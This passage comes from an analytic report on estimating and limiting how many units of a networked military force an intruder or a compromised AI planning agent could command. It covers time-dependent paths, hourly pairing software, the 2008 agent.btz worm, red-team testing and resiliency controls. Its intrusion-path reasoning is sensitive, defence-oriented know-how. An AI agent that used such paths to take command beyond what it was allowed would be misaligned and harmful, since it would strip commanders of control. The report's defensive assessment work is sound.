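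Parts of the idea are already in use. Maven ranks the weapons that could strike each target. In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division used its old artillery software to fire for the last time and moved to a replacement that the U.S. Army said would allow "rapid sensor-to-shooter pairing". By May 2026 two of the division's brigades were using all four layers of Next Generation Command and Control, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*.

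This software changes even when the pairings don't. In *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, Walker (2026) quotes Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian as saying that the system "will never be finished, by design". Developers working beside soldiers can deliver a fix in weeks. Commanders choose their own tools, so a map of one division won't fit another. The Army plans to keep adding and dropping contributing companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). In *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, Williams (2026) reported that it also aimed to synchronise the systems of its two test divisions by the end of 2026. Even the lighter mapping method that researchers offered the Air Force takes a few months, so the map would be out of date before the assessor finished it.

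### Paths that respect time

When links open and close, an intruder can follow a route only if the links open in a usable order. A time-respecting path is a chain of links in which each link is open after the intruder has completed the previous step. If the intruder starts to cross link *i* at time $t_i$ and needs time $d_i$ to do so, then

$$t_{i+1}\ge t_i+d_i \quad\text{and link } i \text{ is open from } t_i \text{ to } t_i+d_i$$

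A snapshot of a changing network can mislead because it contains only the links open at one moment. Suppose one link is open from 09:00 to 10:00 and the next from 11:00 to 12:00. An intruder can cross the first link, wait, and then cross the second, but no snapshot will show the whole route.

The union contains every link that opens at any time in the period, so it can show routes that nobody could follow. *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) gives a small example in which the union has routes in both directions between nodes 1 and 5. Node 5 can reach node 1, but node 1 can never reach node 5, because by the time node 1 connects to its two neighbours, their links to node 5 have closed. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) shows that networks with different histories can produce the same union, so this one-way reach can't be detected from the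 union alone.

In the 40-unit force, the fires system connects to the naval system from 09:00 to 10:00 and from 15:00 to 16:00. In a snapshot taken at noon, an intrusion could reach 34 of the 40 units, because the route to the six ships is closed. Taking the union of all connections open during the day gives 40.

The true figure depends on when the intruder takes over the fires system. Suppose the intruder already controls 24 units through the planning agent, the tasking server and the air control station. Taking the fires system adds 10 batteries. The naval password stored there adds the 6 ships as soon as the link opens, assuming logging in takes almost no time.

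| Intruder takes the fires system at | Reach at 08:45 | Reach at 09:15 | Reach at noon | Reach at 15:15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | 34 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10:30 | 24 | 24 | 34 | 40 |
| 16:30 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The noon snapshot is right for an intruder who arrived at 10:30 but wrong for one who arrived at 08:30 and had entered the naval system three hours before the snapshot. The union is too high for an intruder who arrives at 16:30, who can reach only 34 units until the link opens at 09:00 the next day. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) stresses that whether one node can reach another can be answered only for a stated period. Here the start of that period matters as well as its length.

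The table counts a system as the intruder's once the intruder has taken it over. Between 10:00 and 15:00 the intruder can't send new instructions to the naval system, so the assessor should also find out whether software left there could issue orders by itself.

Delays can also help the defenders. An intruder who takes the fires system at 09:50 and needs half an hour to find the naval password must wait until 15:00 to reach the ships. If defenders remove intruders within four hours, one who arrives at 10:30 is gone by 14:30 and never gets there. *Efficient limited-time reachability estimation in temporal networks* (2019) presents a method for estimating reach when each step must follow the last within a time limit.

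### Three estimates when pairings change every hour

The naval link follows a timetable. To see what happens without one, suppose the imagined force buys pairing software that randomly reassigns all 40 units every hour, placing 10 under each of the four control systems. An intruder has compromised only the tasking server, for an eight-hour shift. If assignments were fixed, the intruder could command the same 10 units for the whole shift.

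| Method | Units within the intruder's reach | Main cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every hour | 10 at any moment | A live record of every link and pairing | Gives no warning of later hours |
| Worst case over all permitted pairings | 40 during the shift | Very little | Often too high |
| Simulate many shifts | 36 on average, almost always 33 to 39 | A realistic model of the pairing software | Misses rare pairings |

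Recomputing the estimate takes little computing power. Most of the effort goes into collecting the data, because every control system has to keep reporting its links, accounts and pairings. The result is most useful after a break-in, and it doesn't help a commander plan tomorrow's operation. If the force has logged the pairings, investigators can list every unit that has been under the tasking server since the intruder arrived. The Army's battlefield prototype kept no record of what its users did, so it could not have supported that search.

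To find the worst case, the assessor needs only the rules about who may control what. Adding a link can never reduce reach, so the assessor can draw every permitted link on one map and trace the paths once, instead of checking each of the about 10²⁴ possible assignments of the 40 units to the four systems. The worst case may be 40 for almost every node, which doesn't help a commander decide which one to protect first, but it is still useful for comparing rules. For example, a rule that kept the six ships permanently under the naval system would lower the worst case for the tasking server from 40 to 34, but only if something outside the pairing software enforced it.

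Simulation shows how much a typical shift differs from the worst one. In the example, a unit avoids the tasking server in any one hour with probability 0.75, and for all eight hours with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.1, so on average 36 of the 40 units come under the intruder's control at some point. Real pairings are not random, so the assessor would have to run a copy of the pairing software on many invented battles and trace the time-respecting paths in each. Keeping only an interval for each link, instead of every contact, may reduce the work. *Exploring concurrency and reachability in the presence of high temporal resolution* (2019) compared this simplified version with full records of contacts in four real networks. The simplified version gave nearly the same reach and slightly overestimated it in data from a high school.

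Simulation can miss rare pairings. If a dangerous pairing appears in none of 1,000 simulated hours, it could still occur in about 0.3% of hours, or roughly once a fortnight, and an intruder who can wait will eventually get it. The assessor should therefore give the commander the worst case to plan against, and the simulated range to show how often the force would come close to it.

### Do changing pairings hinder an intruder?

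Supporters of kill webs expect a changing network to protect a force. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) argues that many possible paths keep a force working when an enemy destroys some of its nodes, and make the force harder to target because its behaviour is unpredictable. O'Donoughue and colleagues likewise see no single point of failure in a mosaic force, since many units can do each job.

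The argument is strong when an enemy needs particular units. An intruder in the tasking server who wants one named ship has a one in four chance of controlling it in any hour and can't choose which hour. An intruder can't carry out an attack that needs 20 units at once from a server that never controls more than 10. Months spent breaking into the system that controls a squadron may be wasted if the squadron has a new controller by the time the intruder succeeds.

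The changes increase the risk from an intruder who would be satisfied with any units. With hourly pairing, the tasking server still has 10 units under it at any one time, but 36 pass through it in a shift instead of 10.

The evidence for the protective effect is also thin. Clark and colleagues measured how many ways a team's units could combine, but their games had no live opponent, so they could not tell whether the variety confused an enemy. In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) studied mosaic forces with a simple mathematical game and called for more realistic versions.

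The software that decides the pairings is a bigger problem. The pairings change every hour, but the software stays in place and handles every unit, so an intruder has the fixed target that a kill web is supposed to remove. In the imagined force, its reach could cover all 40 units from the first hour. Whether that is direct command reach or influence reach depends on where the force records the commander's approval. In the 2020 demonstration, the software sent the chosen plan onward, so an intruder in that software might have been able to send a plan that no commander chose.

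Splitting up the software would limit how many units one compromised copy could reach. Clark and colleagues gave each of their three mosaic planning cells a third of the mosaic units. With the same split, a compromised copy in the imagined force would reach 13 or 14 units. But if every cell runs the same program, one flaw or bad update could affect all three. In their proposal, the software itself also sets the boundaries between cells.

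O'Donoughue and colleagues warn that an adversary could put false messages into command systems to redirect forces. They recommend testing whether a mosaic force can withstand the "failure or compromise" of its parts, but the tests they describe switch off a share of the assets at random. Such a test would rarely pick the pairing software, and when it did, it would measure the effect of losing the software, not of an adversary misusing it. Until someone tests misuse, an assessor should not lower an estimate of reach because the pairings change. A lower estimate would be reasonable if separate teams maintained separate pairing tools and something outside each tool limited the units it could assign.

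## Checking the method against a real intrusion: agent.btz, 2008

The 40-unit force is invented, so we can't tell from its numbers whether the maps would work on a real network. Agent.btz offers a partial check. In 2008 this worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spread through US military networks, including two classified ones. Pentagon officials regarded it as the most serious breach of their classified systems. Enough is public for an assessor to ask what each kind of map would have shown beforehand.

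### How the worm spread and how the Pentagon removed it

Agent.btz spread on flash drives. When someone plugged an infected drive into a Windows computer, a feature called autorun started the worm, which installed itself. From then on it copied itself to every drive plugged into that computer. It also tried to contact a server on the internet for instructions on which files to steal.

*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article, draws on interviews with two dozen officials and others. The agent.btz worm had been on the internet for months when it turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. That October, an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed its signals coming from inside a classified network. It had infected SIPRNet, which the Defense and State departments use for classified material, and JWICS,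 which carries top-secret intelligence.

Less than a day after the NSA's director learned of the worm, his staff had successfully tested a way to answer its signals with an order to shut down. Cleaning the networks took much longer, because staff had to isolate individual computers, take them offline and reformat their hard drives. The Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide from November 2008 until February 2010. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that the clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work, although officials told Nakashima that new infections had tailed off by early 2009.

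The operation also helped create US Cyber Command, the headquarters that defends military networks, though it probably only sped up a change that was already coming. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the command's creation from two existing task forces in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010. General Keith Alexander, its first commander, called the operation "a great catalyst". But Shachtman reports that Pentagon leaders were already considering such a merger before November 2008. In *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, Warner, the command's historian, writes that modest successes by the two task forces helped convince Gates to combine them, and he doesn't mention the worm at that point.

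### Disputed facts

William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a flash drive, someone inserted the drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code loaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which was then fighting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Federal News Network, Lynn later said the person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

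Nakashima's sources were less sure. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, and spent months looking for the first one without finding it. They thought someone in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had probably used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified machine. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, could not confirm another version, in which a spy left the drive in a car park.

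Lynn never named the agency he blamed. In 2011 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dawn, that experts inside and outside the US government strongly suspected Russian intelligence. The article also quoted an analyst who saw signs that the code came from China but thought the operation could still be Russian. Russia had called the accusation groundless in 2008. In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed agent.btz to Russian intelligence services. Russia is therefore the best-supported answer, though some former officials had told Nakashima that a criminal group might have written the worm.

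It is also unclear whether anyone aimed the worm at the military. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, defence officials said the software appeared to be designed for military networks, but admitted that they didn't know its source or the motive behind it. Some of the troops who cleaned it up doubted the official account. The worm belonged to a family that Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007, and by 2011 Kaspersky was detecting it in 147 countries. This spread suggests that most copies had no particular target, but someone could still have directed one version at the Pentagon.

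Lynn wrote only that the worm had set up a position from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, but Threatpost reported that data "was then transferred". Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that secrets had reached an enemy, or even that the worm had contacted its controller. Shachtman points out that SIPRNet and JWICS had minimal connections to the public internet, so an intruder might never have learned that the worm was inside them.

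That argument overlooks the flash drives, which could have carried data out of a classified network the same way they brought the worm in. According to Securelist, when the worm couldn't send its data over the internet, it saved them in a file on the drive. If someone then plugged the drive into another infected computer, the worm copied the file there. The file held details of the infected machine and logs of the worm's activity, which are much less damaging than battle plans but would help someone map the network. Red October, a spying program that Kaspersky analysed separately, also searched drives for these files, and anyone could have looked up their encryption key, which researchers had published in 2008.

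### Where the figure of 300,000 comes from

Online summaries of the attack often say, without giving a source, that the worm infected 300,000 computers. The figure doesn't appear in the accounts by Lynn, Nakashima or Shachtman, or in the Los Angeles Times report. It would be about 4% of the seven million devices that Lynn counted on the military's networks, so its size doesn't rule it out, but we could not trace it to a source.

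The counts that do have a source cover computers around the world. GigaLaw's *Russian Virus Blamed for Attack on U.S. Military* (2014) quotes a Kaspersky research director's estimate of at least 400,000 infected computers across Russia and Europe, based on detections by the company's antivirus software. Securelist's own figures are lower, at 63,021 users in 2011, 30,923 in 2012 and 13,832 in 2013. The rest of the 400,000 would have to come from earlier years. None of these figures measures infections on classified American machines, which are very unlikely to have run Kaspersky's software. GigaLaw's summary mentions "hundreds of thousands of PCs" and Central Command in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could easily take the number as a count of Central Command's computers. The 300,000 may have come from a similar mistake, but that is a guess.

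Officials could not say how many computers or drives the worm had infected, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. Chilton (2010), then head of US Strategic Command, which oversaw the defence of military networks, explained part of the reason in *2010 Cyberspace Symposium*. He recalled asking how many computers were on the network and how staff had configured them, and getting no answer "in over a month". Each part of the military was keeping its records in its own way.

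### What maps made in 2008 would have shown

If the Pentagon couldn't list its computers, nobody could have drawn a complete map of any kind. But suppose an assessor had a perfect inventory of one headquarters, with machines on both the unclassified and classified networks.

A dependency map built from interviews would have had the best chance of including the drives. Officers used them to download combat imagery and share reports, and many wore them on lanyards, so an interviewer who asked how imagery reached a unit might well have heard about them. But she would have recorded the drive as something a task needs and asked what would happen without it. The map would have linked the task to the drive without showing that the drive also connected two networks. A map built from network logs would have left out the drives.

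The ban on thumb drives later unintentionally supplied the missing part of the dependency map. It was in effect the switch-off test that Schulz and colleagues later proposed, applied to every thumb drive the Pentagon had. Complaints from officers in the field showed which work had relied on the drives.

An attack graph built from scans and firewall rules would have stopped at the edge of the classified network because the firewall rules let almost nothing across. A scanner might have reported that autorun was on, but the two attack-graph rules used for the 40-unit force let an intruder take over a machine only after connecting to it over the network, which the worm did not need to do.

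The identity graph would have failed for a different reason. A soldier who carried files between the networks would have had an account on each, but each network's directory would have listed only the account on that network, so the graph would have shown two unconnected accounts. Joining it to the attack graph would not have helped, since neither graph contained the link that the worm used.

This gap was easy to overlook even after the clean-up. In the same 2010 speech, Chilton complained that people describe the internet as a cloud when it is "wires and boxes". He asked for a shared picture of the networks that would show their physical links, and named fibre optics, copper, satellite links and ground stations, but not the removable drives that officers carried.

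### Adding links that people carry

To include removable media, the assessor adds a rule to the three already in use. Let *d* be a drive, or anything else that a person carries from one machine to another:

$$\text{controls}(h_1)\wedge\text{carried}(d,h_1,h_2)\wedge\text{runs}(h_2,d)\Rightarrow\text{controls}(h_2)$$

If someone takes a drive from a machine an intruder controls and plugs it into a second machine that runs programs from the drive, the intruder's program gets control of the second machine too. With autorun switched off, the second machine doesn't run the program unless the user opens an infected file by hand.

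Suppose the imagined force permanently closes the link between the fires system and the naval system. The maps would now give a network reach of 34, because they show no other route to the six ships. But the escort plan still has to reach the naval system, so an officer copies it onto a drive at 18:00 each day and carries it across. The actual network reach is therefore still 40. An intruder who takes over the fires system at 16:30 could have a program on the naval system that evening, instead of having to wait until 09:00 the next morning under the old timetable. Closing the link has let an intruder who starts at that hour reach the ships sooner, although the maps show them as cut off.

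The assessor can find these links by asking staff how they move files between networks that don't connect. Windows also records the drives that people plug in, so the same serial number on machines in two networks shows that a drive has crossed between them. Anyone with an account on both networks is a likely carrier. The list should include memory cards, discs, and laptops that engineers plug into aircraft or launchers, with the direction and frequency of each transfer. An infected drive can still work after weeks in a drawer, so the time limits on a path should allow for such delays. Where people swap drives freely, as they did in 2008, listing every transfer is impractical, and it is safer to treat all machines that accept drives as linked to each other.

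Staff who retype data from one system into another also link the two systems. Retyping can pass on a false position, though not a program, so the link belongs in the estimate of influence reach.

### Spread without command

No public account describes agent.btz giving a unit an order, changing one or altering a plan. Its known purpose was theft. Senior officials rejected a proposal to use offensive tools against it on nonmilitary networks because it appeared to be espionage rather than an attack.

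The case is therefore strong evidence about network reach, because it showed that paths led from the public internet into SIPRNet and JWICS, which people believed were separate from it. The number of machines those paths led to is unknown, so the case can't be used to check a numerical estimate. It is weaker evidence about intrusion reach, because the worm's code ran on classified machines but, as far as anyone has shown, never received an instruction there.

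Commanding forces over a hand-carried link is harder than stealing data over it. An intruder who can reach the naval system only through the 18:00 drive has to write every order in advance and can't react to events or correct a mistake until the next trip. The program would also have to produce orders in the naval system's format, and the ships' captains would still check them, so direct command reach stays at 4 whether or not the assessor counts the drive.

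Something worse may have happened without being reported. Route Fifty's *Malware targets U.S. military computers* (2008) reported that officials would not say whether the worm could have affected critical systems. Two years later, Lynn did not disclose whether there had been any other repercussions, according to the Associated Press (2010). The incident also doesn't show that an intruder on those networks could not have commanded units, since whoever wrote the worm may never have tried. SIPRNet held battle plans that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan were using, and someone able to change them would have had influence reach without sending an order.

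### Timing the answer to "how many machines?"

An assessor can turn Chilton's question into a measurement by asking the owners of a control system for a list of every machine connected to it, including how each is set up and whether it accepts removable media, and recording how long the answer takes. The assessor can then check a sample of the list by walking round the building. The report should give the response time beside the estimate of reach, because an estimate built on a list that took a month to compile describes the network as it was a month ago.

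After Buckshot Yankee, the Pentagon sped up its installation of software that reports on each computer automatically. A year earlier it had planned to finish installing the software by 2015, and by May 2010 installation was under way. The software shortens the wait only for machines that run it, so the assessor should also find out how many machines lack it.

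## Testing the estimate with table-top exercises and mock attacks

In 2008 a worm infection showed the Pentagon that its classified networks had a connection missing from its maps. An assessor can look for such connections earlier by asking people to play the enemy, first in a table-top exercise and then in a mock attack on the real network. The US Defense Department runs both kinds of test, but it designed them to measure harm to a mission, so an assessor has to adapt them to estimate how much of a force one compromised system could command.

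### A mock attack on paper

In a cyber table-top exercise, the players talk through an attack without touching a live system. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) divides them into three teams. The operational team consists of people who use, maintain and defend the system, and it carries out an ordinary mission. The opposing team, usually four to eight specialists in attacking computers, tries to make the mission fail. A control team chooses the mission, sets the rules and keeps the notes. The work has four steps:

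1. **Preparation (30 to 60 days).** The control team decides which systems are in scope, collects their design documents and drafts two scales from 1 to 5, one for an attack's likelihood and one for its impact on the mission.
2. **Exercise (3 to 5 days).** The operational team describes the mission in order, from planning to the maintenance afterwards. The opposing team proposes attacks one at a time, naming the system it would hit, the moment and the intended effect. The operators explain how they would respond and what the mission would lose.
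3. **Analysis (30 to 60 days).** A smaller group meets three times, gives each attack its own row in a table and settles its two scores.
4. **Reporting.** The group places each attack on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact and recommends what to fix or test first.

On one sample scale, delaying the mission by less than five minutes scores 1 for impact, and delaying it by more than two and a half hours scores 5. Likelihood depends on how much effort the attack takes and how often the technique works, but not on whether any enemy intends to try it. This suits an estimate of command reach, which also assumes the compromise has happened.

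The Department of War describes the method as lightweight and cheaper than its alternatives, but the first three steps take two to four months. The exercise can start before the system is built, because the players can work from a design.

A table-top exercise can't give an upper limit on a compromised system's reach. The Department of War writes that table-tops are "not meant to produce an exhaustive list" of attacks, and the opposing team's proposals only have to be plausible. The players also can't follow an attack beyond the systems in scope. A sample exercise about surveillance drones includes the drone and its ground station but excludes radar aircraft and air traffic control, and assumes that all satellite links work. If a table-top on the imagined force covered only the planning agent and the tasking server, the players would never get to the 20 crewed aircraft.

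Results also depend on who runs the exercise. *Research Insights*, published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, described earlier cyber table-tops as "executed inconsistently". The institute's researchers tried to fix this by training facilitators.

To estimate command reach with a table-top exercise, an assessor would have to change what the players look for and record. The guide suggests eight objectives for the opposing team: gaining access, moving through the network, blocking communications, altering messages, degrading sensors, causing false faults, destroying things and stealing data. The assessor should add a ninth, giving a unit an order, which the list omits, though altering a message could come close.

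The analysis table also needs a column for the units affected. Suppose the players give two attacks the same scores, 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. One sends the four uncrewed aircraft home, and the other uses a false warning to persuade an officer to divert all 20 crewed aircraft. Both fall in the same square of the grid, although the second moves five times as many units. The guide also puts the steps for gaining access and moving between systems in a separate table without impact scores, because those steps do no harm by themselves. They do affect how many units an attacker can command, so the assessor should list the units that each step helps the attacker reach.

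A count of units might also help the commanders who receive the results. In May 2025, a Pentagon official, McKeown, said that the department publishes its analyses of weapon systems, but that he didn't think the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) understood what the findings meant for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Two kinds of live test

A table-top produces a list of attacks to try. US weapon programmes then go through two live tests.

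In the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the system's owners. They can ask for documents and accounts, look for as many weaknesses as time allows, and try to exploit them. They then list the weaknesses and what an intruder could do with each. The assessment comes close to measuring intrusion reach, because the testers can search thoroughly without having to hide. It measures mission effect only indirectly, since somebody has to judge what a weakness would mean in an operation.

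In the adversarial assessment, a red team (testers who imitate an enemy) attacks while a military unit uses the system to carry out its mission. Observers record whether the defenders notice, how they respond, how long they take to recover and which parts of the mission fail. If causing a real effect would be too dangerous, experts judge what it would have been. This test can provide evidence about direct command reach and influence reach, because real crews can obey, query or ignore an order, but only if the red team is allowed to send one.

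A test may not cover all the software at a site. An air operations centre is the headquarters that plans and directs air operations in a region, so many aircraft take their missions from its software. In February 2025 the Air Force carried out a cooperative assessment at one of these centres. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the test was adequate for finding weaknesses in the older software. The newer software was also on site, but the testers couldn't collect usable data on it because of operational constraints, decisions about system administration and too little support from the programme office. The same thing had happened during the 2024 tests. An assessor who heard only that the centre had undergone a cooperative assessment might wrongly assume that the test covered both the older and newer software.

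### Three sets of results

The best-known early exercise was Eligible Receiver 97, in June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the US change its policies. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) reconstructed the exercise from declassified documents. The first phase of the scenario targeted the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities, and the second targeted military telephones, fax machines and computers, beginning with US Pacific Command. The documents revealed a third, physical phase, in which role-players hijacked a ship at sea.

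The red team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his team had done only about 30% of what it could have. According to an official video, the team "significantly" affected the command and control of US forces. The shock led the Pentagon to create its first joint command for defending networks, a forerunner of US Cyber Command, in December 1998.

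The exercise is evidence that outsiders with modest tools could disrupt command, but the declassified accounts don't give the number of units affected, which an estimate of reach needs. Losing contact with a headquarters is also different from receiving false orders from it. The 30% figure is the red team's own estimate, and Abernethy has campaigned to make the exercise better known.

GAO reviewed the cybersecurity of weapon systems in 2018, when the Defense Department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion developing its major systems (HSToday, *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*). GAO reported that between 2012 and 2017, testers found weaknesses serious enough to threaten the mission in nearly all the systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of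 it within a day. GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, because some programmes had gone untested and the tests didn't cover the full range of threats. These results show how far an intruder can get inside one weapon system. How much of a force the intruder could command depends on how many systems share a controller.

In later tests, during the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E found six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand attack, four not survivable and two partly survivable. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had been survivable. The increase could be due to chance, since a group of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about 12% of the time if the true rate were still 30%. DOT&E rated 16 of the 26 tests in fiscal 2025 as fully adequate.

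In 2023 DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" attacks using radio signals had critically disrupted missions. An assessor who maps only cables and logins could miss a route that uses radio signals.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office behind these figures cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former size. The fiscal year ended four months later, so it is too early to tell from the annual report how the cut affected testing. The share of adequate tests that year was similar to earlier years. The office ran or supported more than 70 cyber assessment events, compared with 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of event.

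The results have also become harder for outsiders to find. In 2026 the Defense Department removed the links to the office's annual reports from its website, calling this a security measure. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published copies and said the files themselves were still reachable on 17 August.

### Why a mock attack can understate reach

A red team in an exercise usually has to stop well short of what an enemy would do, because commanders want to train their staff and an attack that shut down the headquarters would end the training. In 2022 DOT&E called for every major exercise to include a cyber "fight-through objective", so that troops would practise continuing under attack. In 2025 commands were still cautious and allowed "controlled, low-impact effects".

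In 2025, DOT&E found that some networks and subsystems were closed to cyber testers, and it listed this as a limitation. In the 40-unit force, commanders might reasonably forbid testers to touch the fires system while its ten batteries are on duty. The results would then leave out those batteries and the six ships, because the path to the ships runs through the fires system.

Many testers also stop once they have proved they can get in. A team that logs in to the air control station and takes a screenshot has shown that intrusion reach includes 20 crewed aircraft, but not whether the crews would fly a mission sent from there.

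A two-day test can also miss a link that opens only once a week. To address this, DOT&E supported six longer campaigns in 2025, in which red teams stayed on networks and used access gained in one command to target activity in another command's region. These campaigns are better evidence of reach, because an exercise confined to one command can't show a path to another's units.

The testers may be less capable than the enemy they imitate. In 2018 and again in 2025, DOT&E observed that red teams were having more trouble breaking in and keeping their access. Better defences would explain that, but so would red teams falling behind. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between the teams and hostile states, and in 2025 the office still wanted more resources for them. AI models that can break into a hardened test network unaided may widen the gap unless the red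 teams use them too.

Defenders may also be unusually well prepared during mock attacks. Navy ships reported more incidents during mock attacks in 2025. DOT&E attributed this to the specialists on board and the response plans they circulated before each assessment. A ship without that help might notice fewer incidents.

### Why it can overstate reach

Other conditions favour the attackers. Testers often receive documents and logins that an intruder would have to steal, and a table-top may assume an insider at the base. This distorts an estimate of command reach less than it might seem, because the estimate assumes the planning agent is already compromised, so testers should begin with its access. They would overstate its reach only if they also had something the agent lacks, such as an administrator's password for the fires system. The assessor should therefore compare the testers' starting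 access with the agent's, item by item.

Defenders who don't know about the test, or who have orders to let it run, may leave an intruder alone for longer than they would in a war. This affects any estimate that covers a set period. If defenders in a war would have cut off the intruder after four hours, a system that the testers took over on the second day counts toward the estimate only if the estimate assumes that nobody is watching.

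### Scoring a prediction

To test an estimate with an exercise, the assessor should first write down the expected result. The prediction should specify the starting node, its access, the length of the test, the rules and the measure of reach, and name each unit the assessor expects to be reached. Someone outside the assessment and testing teams should keep it sealed until the end. Otherwise the testers may follow the prediction and never look for links it leaves out, and the assessor may be tempted to adjust the list.

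Let *P* be the set of units in the prediction and *E* the set that the testers reached. Two counts compare them:

$$\text{missed}=|E\setminus P|,\qquad \text{unconfirmed}=|P\setminus E|$$

The first is the number of units reached but not predicted, and the second the number predicted but not reached. Suppose testers start with the planning agent's access to the imagined force and may not touch the fires system. They use the agent's permission to write to the tasking server, find the login stored on the data layer, and enter the air control station. They have reached 4 + 20 = 24 units. Three of the earlier maps would score as follows:

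| Map behind the prediction | Units predicted | Reached and predicted | Missed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses only | 14 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Accounts only | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| The two graphs joined | 40 | 24 | 0 | 16 |

The accounts map got a perfect score by luck, because the rules put the one system it misses, the fires system, off limits. The joined map's 16 unconfirmed units are the ten batteries and six ships that the testers had no chance to reach. Leaving out those 16 makes the comparison fair, and the two maps then tie. The exercise rules out the map of known weaknesses but doesn't show which of the other two is better.

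A single missed unit disproves an upper limit, whatever the test conditions. The assessor should find the link that the map lacked and then search for similar ones. An unconfirmed unit may mean that the map is wrong, that the defenders stopped the testers, or that the testers ran out of time. The testers should therefore log where and why they stopped for each system they failed to take over. Unconfirmed units still matter because an assessor could avoid missing any unit by always predicting the whole force.

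To measure direct command reach, testers need to enter a control system and also check whether its orders are accepted. With the commander's agreement, they could send a harmless order, such as a test route for uncrewed aircraft parked in their hangars, and count how many aircraft accept it. If attackers and defenders share findings during the event, owners may fix weaknesses within hours. The log should also record these changes, because the prediction describes the network as it stood at the start.

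Sommestad and Sandström published a test of the attack-graph tool MulVAL that used this kind of scoring, but they scored machines in fictional organisations rather than units in a force.

Military testers have worked on predicting the effects of a compromise and on measuring them in exercises. The Department of Defense's *Integrating Network Risk Analysis Methodologies into C2BMC System Test Evaluation Exercise* used a risk analysis of the missile-defence command system to help plan exercises, and recommended further work with operators and planners. Two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses studied exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2016 using data on detection, defensive responses and operational effects. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* called for using exercise data to check complex models. But the exercise results that commands receive are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether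 anyone has compared a predicted list of units with the units a red team reached. A command that made this comparison could publish the number of units predicted and the number reached without naming a unit or a weakness.

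## Limiting reach and measuring whether the limits work

Once a map or a mock attack has shown how many units a compromised node could command, the commander has to decide what to change. Keeping intruders out is only part of the answer, because every estimate so far starts from a node that already acts against its owners. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) start from the same assumption in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide to cyber resiliency engineering for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They assume that a capable adversary will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time, and they want engineers to build systems that limit the damage and keep essential work going.

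### Designing for a compromise that has already happened

Ross and colleagues set four goals, which are to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble. They break these down into eight objectives, two of which directly concern reach. "Continue" means keeping essential missions running for as long as possible, and "constrain" means limiting the damage. They also list 14 techniques for meeting the objectives. The table applies four of them to the 40-unit force.

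| Technique | Meaning | Use in the imagined force |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege restriction | Limit rights according to the user and the circumstances | The planning agent loses its administrator rights on the data layer |
| Segmentation | Separate systems by importance and trustworthiness | Engineers close the link from the agent to the fires system |
| Non-persistence | Keep access and services only for a limited time | The agent's login token expires after each planning session |
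| Analytic monitoring | Watch behaviour continuously | Staff compare the tasks sent with the day's plan |

The joined graph of weaknesses and credentials shows how much the first two changes reduce intrusion reach. Without administrator rights on the data layer, an intruder at the agent can't read the login for the air control station, and reach falls from 40 units to 20. Also closing the link to the fires system cuts off the ten batteries and six ships, leaving 4 units. An intruder who found a new weakness in the data layer could still reach the 20 crewed aircraft.

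Neither change depends on anyone noticing the intruder. Ross and colleagues likewise say that a system can withstand an attack even if nobody detects it or staff mistake it for a user's error. Monitoring, however, helps only when somebody acts on what it shows.

Engineers can't simply apply all 14 techniques, because some of them conflict with each other. Redundancy, for example, keeps a mission going but gives an intruder a second place from which to send orders, as with the backup server in the NATO scenario.

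### Choosing what to measure

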